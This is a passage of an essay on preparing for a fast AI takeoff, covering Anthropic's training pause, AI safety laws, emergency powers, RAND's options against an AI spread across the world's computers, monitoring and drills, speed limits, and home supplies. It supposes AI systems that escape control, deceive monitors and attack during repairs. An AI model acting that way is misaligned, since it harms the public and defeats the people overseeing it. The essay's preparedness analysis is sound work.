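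Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pre-training its next AI model by at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues, but dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work and more than 100 others are due to follow. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities and may extend the delay in January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

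The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. Evaluators working inside the company could check both, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complains that AI companies have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

These cases are good evidence that a company can stop expensive work within days when it believes the danger is real. They are weaker evidence about a takeoff, when stopping might mean giving up a lead the company thinks is decisive. The pauses were also uncoordinated, so a rival could keep working during each one.

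### Laws and emergency powers

New York's RAISE Act, which covers large AI developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year after the governor signed it. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and Australia's government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. A three-month takeoff could begin after a law is signed and end before it takes effect.

Once a law is in force, its deadlines can be much shorter. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they establish that it happened. California's law, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If OpenAI had told Australia within 72 hours of recording the Medicare incident, the government would have known by mid-August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But developers send RAISE reports to New York officials, not to foreign victims, and an incident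 in which nobody was hurt might not count.

Governments can use emergency powers to act within hours. On 11 September 2001, American aviation officials ordered all civil aircraft to land about an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, and nearly all had landed about two and a half hours later. In Britain, ministers can make emergency regulations before Parliament votes, but these lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them.

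At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later. The order did not require it to stop training models anywhere.

Stopping an AI model everywhere would be harder than grounding all aircraft. Air traffic controllers can talk to pilots, and every pilot knows how to land. Officials trying to stop a model would need to know which data centres were running it, and they could not order a foreign company or someone who had stolen a copy to switch it off. Emergency powers can also be abused, as South Korea's declaration of martial law showed in 2024.

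### Plans for an AI emergency

No government appears to have published a detailed plan for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, mentions AI security. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 told officials to add AI to the government's existing procedures for cyber incidents. After the Medicare breach, Australia set up a taskforce to examine whether its procedures suit incidents caused by AI. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help each find out whether the other was behind an attack.

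The lack of a dedicated plan matters less for handling the effects of a takeoff than for stopping the AI. A plan for restoring electricity or distributing water is useful whatever caused the failure, but few existing plans cover how to remove a hostile program from thousands of data centres.

The options for doing that are poor. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Michael Vermeer considered three ways to fight an AI that had spread across the world's computers:

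- Set off nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground.
- Shut down large parts of the internet.
- Release other software to hunt the AI or compete with it for computing power.

He doubted that any of these would work reliably, and the first two would cause enormous damage. Even a short internet shutdown would stop card payments and supermarket orders, so the response, rather than the attack, might leave people without food. A useful plan would therefore specify in advance which networks must stay connected and who may disconnect the rest.

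### Early warning and drills

The Medicare timeline gives a rough idea of how much time different reforms could save. Continuous monitoring by OpenAI might have removed most of the first 54 days. Without any new technology, a duty to tell victims within 72 hours would have saved almost four weeks, and an inbox that staff watched day and night would have saved a day and a half.

OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review of billions of runs. If a detector raised a false alarm in one run per million, it would produce 1,000 false alarms per billion runs, and people who investigate mostly false alarms may be slow to believe a real one. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

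Drills are comparatively cheap. A company could, without warning, tell its night staff to stop a harmless training run and time their response. Such a drill might have revealed before 20 September that the automatic stop didn't work and that staff weren't sure what to do. It wouldn't prepare them for an AI that deceived the monitors, but it would shorten the part of the response that depends on people.

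A takeoff is harder to warn of early than a break-in. Anthropic couldn't tell to within about four months when it had crossed a research-speed threshold. A warning with that much uncertainty could arrive after a three-month takeoff had ended, so safeguards would need to start well below the dangerous level.

### Speed limits

A speed limit on AI development would give people more time at every stage. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued for slowing improvements in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes speed limits as one of five principles for legislation. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a public agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version that exempts safety and security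 research.

A waiting period slows a takeoff most when the cycles of improvement are short. Adding 14 days lengthens a six-month cycle by only 8% but triples a one-week cycle. In the earlier example with r = 2, ten doublings take just under 12 months. If each doubling required a new model and work stopped for 14 days after each one, the ten doublings would take nearly 17 months. With 90-day waits, they would take about three and a half years. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

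In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if the dangerous point is six generations of models away, 14 days for each adds up to only 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a law banning superintelligent AI. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

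His reply is also an argument against a speed limit in only one country, but a weaker one, because that country would give up less of a lead. Enforcement may be the bigger problem. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, the company decides whether a project counts as safety research or capability research, and much work on making models reliable could count as either. Even so, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would prevent the short cycles that a takeoff lasting days requires, if someone could check that developers obeyed it.

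### Supplies at home

Households have to manage on their own supplies until companies and governments fix the problem. In March 2025 the European Commission urged people to keep enough essential supplies for at least 72 hours. Finland and the Netherlands also advise three days, Sweden and Norway a week, and Germany ten days if possible. The American Red Cross suggests two weeks of supplies for people sheltering at home. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, also argues for one or two weeks.

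Food for the longer period costs little. Two weeks' food for a British family of four costs roughly £320, at about £40 per person per week, and the family can eat it and replace it as it ages. Water is harder to store because the same family, drinking three litres each a day, would need 168 litres, which weigh 168 kilograms.

Past disruptions are a rough guide to what each stock would cover.

| Disruption | Three days' supplies | Two weeks' supplies |
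|---|---|---|
| A blackout like Iberia's in 2025 | Enough | Enough |
| A week without running water, as in Jackson | Too little | Enough |
| Food deliveries down by a fifth for three weeks | Food lasts 15 days | Enough |
| A dangerous epidemic | A few days without shopping | Two weeks without shopping |
| No electricity for a year | Little help | Little help |

In the third row, the family uses its own stock only for the missing fifth of its food, so three days' worth lasts 15 days. A modest stock is also useful because a household that already has food doesn't have to join a rush to the shops. If half the customers of the imaginary shop stayed at home while the others bought twice as much as usual, its four days of stock would last four days without deliveries, instead of the two days it would last if every customer bought double.

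Cold killed most of the Texans who died in the 2021 storm, and warm bedding and a heated place to go protect against it better than food and water do. People who depend on medicines or electrical equipment need their own plan. A battery radio and some cash help when phones and card payments fail. None of these supplies would protect a household from an eviction, an armed gang or a forged order to the police.

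### Whether preparation is pointless

Stored food would not save anyone if a superintelligent AI tried to kill everyone, and it would not make such an attack less likely. In Yudkowsky's scenario, people die within seconds, too quickly to use any supplies. A person who is sure that every bad takeoff ends with everyone dead has no reason to store supplies for one.

The usual reply is that most plausible disruptions are partial and temporary, and the cases in earlier sections support this. Most people in Spain had electricity again by the next morning, UNFI kept delivering most of its food, and Ukraine's hacked power companies restored supply within six hours. An AI that needed electricity and human workers would also have reasons to keep some services running.

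But these were accidents or attacks by people with limited abilities, so they can't show how long failures would last during a fast takeoff. A capable AI could attack again during repairs or hit many suppliers at once. The reply is therefore sound for incidents that today's agents might cause, but much less certain for a superhuman system trying to stop repairs.

A household can decide whether to store two weeks of supplies without settling this dispute. Someone who thought nine out of ten AI disasters would be impossible to survive could still benefit from the supplies in the tenth, or in an ordinary winter storm. This reasoning doesn't apply to very large stocks. A year's food would cost about 2,100 pounds per person, take up a great deal of space, and help mainly in rare disasters in which heating, clean water and safety might fail as well.
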